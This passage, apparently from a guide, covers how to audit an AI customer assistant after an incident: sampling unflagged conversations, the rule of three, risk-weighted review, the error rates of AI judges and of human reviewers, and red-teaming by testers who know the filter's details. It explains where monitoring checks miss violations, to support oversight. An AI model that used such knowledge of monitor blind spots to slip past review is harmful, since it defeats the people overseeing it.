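No formula helps when a check flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The assistant's automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 separate defects in them. With a flag rate of zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the sensitivity, so the check's results could not be used to estimate how many defects there were.

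A language model read each conversation and noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220. The alarm stayed silent because these notes had no effect on the final verdict, which depended only on whether the assistant had crashed, failed to answer or broken a few fixed tests. Inserting a violation and following it all the way to the alarm would have revealed this at once. The insurer should follow its own inserted cases this far, and confirm that each one it expects to be caught appears on the reviewers' screen and in the daily count.

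### Auditing unflagged conversations

Inserted cases measure only the kinds of violation that someone thought of. To find other kinds, people have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find no violations. If a share v of the unflagged conversations are violations, the chance that a sample of n contains none is (1 − v)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when v is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean reviews, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n. For 3,000 reviews, that limit is 0.1%, so there could still be 100 violations a day among 100,000 conversations. On the replayed storm day, the check flagged 50 of an estimated 83 violations, so it missed about 33. With that many misses, an audit of 3,000 conversations would find no violations more than a third of the time.

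Reviewers would need about 30,000 clean reviews to bring the limit down to 10 a day. At two minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of reading.

The reviewers can do better by concentrating on conversations where a violation is most likely. Suppose 2,000 of the unflagged conversations involve a question about someone else's policy, or a session in which the assistant opened someone else's record. If the reviewers check 600 of these and find no violations, the upper limit for the group is 3/600 × 2,000 = 10 missed violations, or about 8 after correcting for the large share of the group they reviewed. If the 33 missed violations had all been in this group, the reviewers should have found about ten. Finding none would therefore mean that the misses are elsewhere, or that the inserted cases were harder to catch than real ones. Some of the sample still has to come from the other 98,000 conversations,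 because reviewing this group gives no limit for them.

Pinterest uses this approach every day. Dobi and colleagues sample content for review with a probability that rises with its risk score and the number of times people have seen it, then weight each result by the inverse of that probability. If the insurer reads 30% of the risky group and 1% of the rest, a violation found in the risky group counts as about three, and one found elsewhere counts as 100. Using the risk scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in Pinterest's sample. The sample doesn't depend on Pinterest's enforcement thresholds, so changing a threshold can't make the measured problem shrink.

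Pinterest has a language model label most of its sample, and people check some of the labels. Relying on the model this way is sensible only if tests have shown that it applies the rule in question accurately. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether AI agents follow policies, two of the researchers labelled about 200 cases and compared their labels with an AI judge's. The researchers found violations in 20% of the cases, while the judge flagged 77%. The judge raised 121 false alarms and missed four violations, so an insurer that relied on such a judge would spend most of its review time on false alarms.

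People miss cases too. Zhang and colleagues had two people read the same 80 conversations separately. One flagged 15 and the other 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect. If the insurer's reviewers catch 80% of the violations they read, 3,000 clean reviews count as only 2,400, and the limit rises from 100 a day to 125. Having two people read each conversation in the risky group would help.

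The rule of three also applies to tests before release. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small model to compare passwords and similar secrets in a way that doesn't leak information through timing. They ran the original and the retrained model 2,000 times each and typically saw no failures from either. This limits both failure rates to about 0.15% but can't show whether the training helped. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to establish that it did.

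The rate of a rare failure can be estimated with fewer runs than it would take to count the failures directly. Training changes the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. One method reverses this change and exaggerates the reversal until failures are common enough to count, then uses the count to estimate the rate in the real model. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. That is accurate enough to tell one failure in 1,000 from one in 100,000, but the method could easily miss a repair that halved the rate. It also requires the full token probabilities from the model before and after training, which companies that host models may not provide.

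### Testers who know the fix

The remaining test is to have testers who know how the repair works try to break the system. The insurer's testers should know which text the filter blocks, how the exception is worded and what the lookup tool compares. An attacker would have to discover these details by trial and error, but several hundred customers together may make enough attempts in a day to do the same. The testers should use accounts and policies created for the test, and judge success by the lookup tool's log and the system's replies, not by whether the check raised a flag.

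If the testers find nothing, the value of that result depends on how thoroughly they searched. Iranmanesh and colleagues make the same point about their attacking agent, which works within a fixed budget. Whoever decides whether to close the incident needs to know, for example, that two testers spent three days and made 400 attempts, not just that the system passed. Any attack that works goes into the permanent set of test cases, and the engineers start again.

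### When to close an incident

The insurer should set its criteria before it sees the results, since by then everyone will want to be finished. For this incident they might be:

- The saved conversations and the variants kept back from the engineers produce no more violations than ordinary traffic does, over repeated runs and with inconclusive runs left out.
- Harmless neighbours get correct answers at least as often as before the incident.
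- Estimated real violations, corrected for the check's sensitivity, are back at their normal level, and a comparison with the unrepaired copy shows that the fixes are part of the reason.
- The check catches at least as many inserted violations as it did before.
- Audits put the number of missed violations in the high-risk group below an agreed limit.
- Testers who know the fix have used up an agreed amount of effort without getting through.
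- Every temporary measure, such as the block on the staff message, has an owner and a date for review.

The incident stays open under these criteria. The replayed storm day still has about 83 real violations, compared with about 22 on a normal day (20 flagged, at a sensitivity of 90%). The retrained check also fails, with a sensitivity of 60%. The insurer can address that immediately by restoring the old check, though this will produce more false flags, while the engineers find out what the remaining violations have in common.

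The insurer should reopen the incident if a customer or reviewer confirms a new case with the same cause, if someone finds a way around the fix, or if the share of inserted violations that the check catches falls below the agreed level. A rise in flags should not be the only trigger. In a later batch of the coffee assistant's conversations, Zhang and colleagues' reviewers found that several earlier fixes had stopped working, and the automatic check had not reported any of them as failures. The insurer should also rerun all the tests whenever it changes the rule, the check or the lookup tool, when the company that hosts its model releases a new version, and on the first day of the next big storm.
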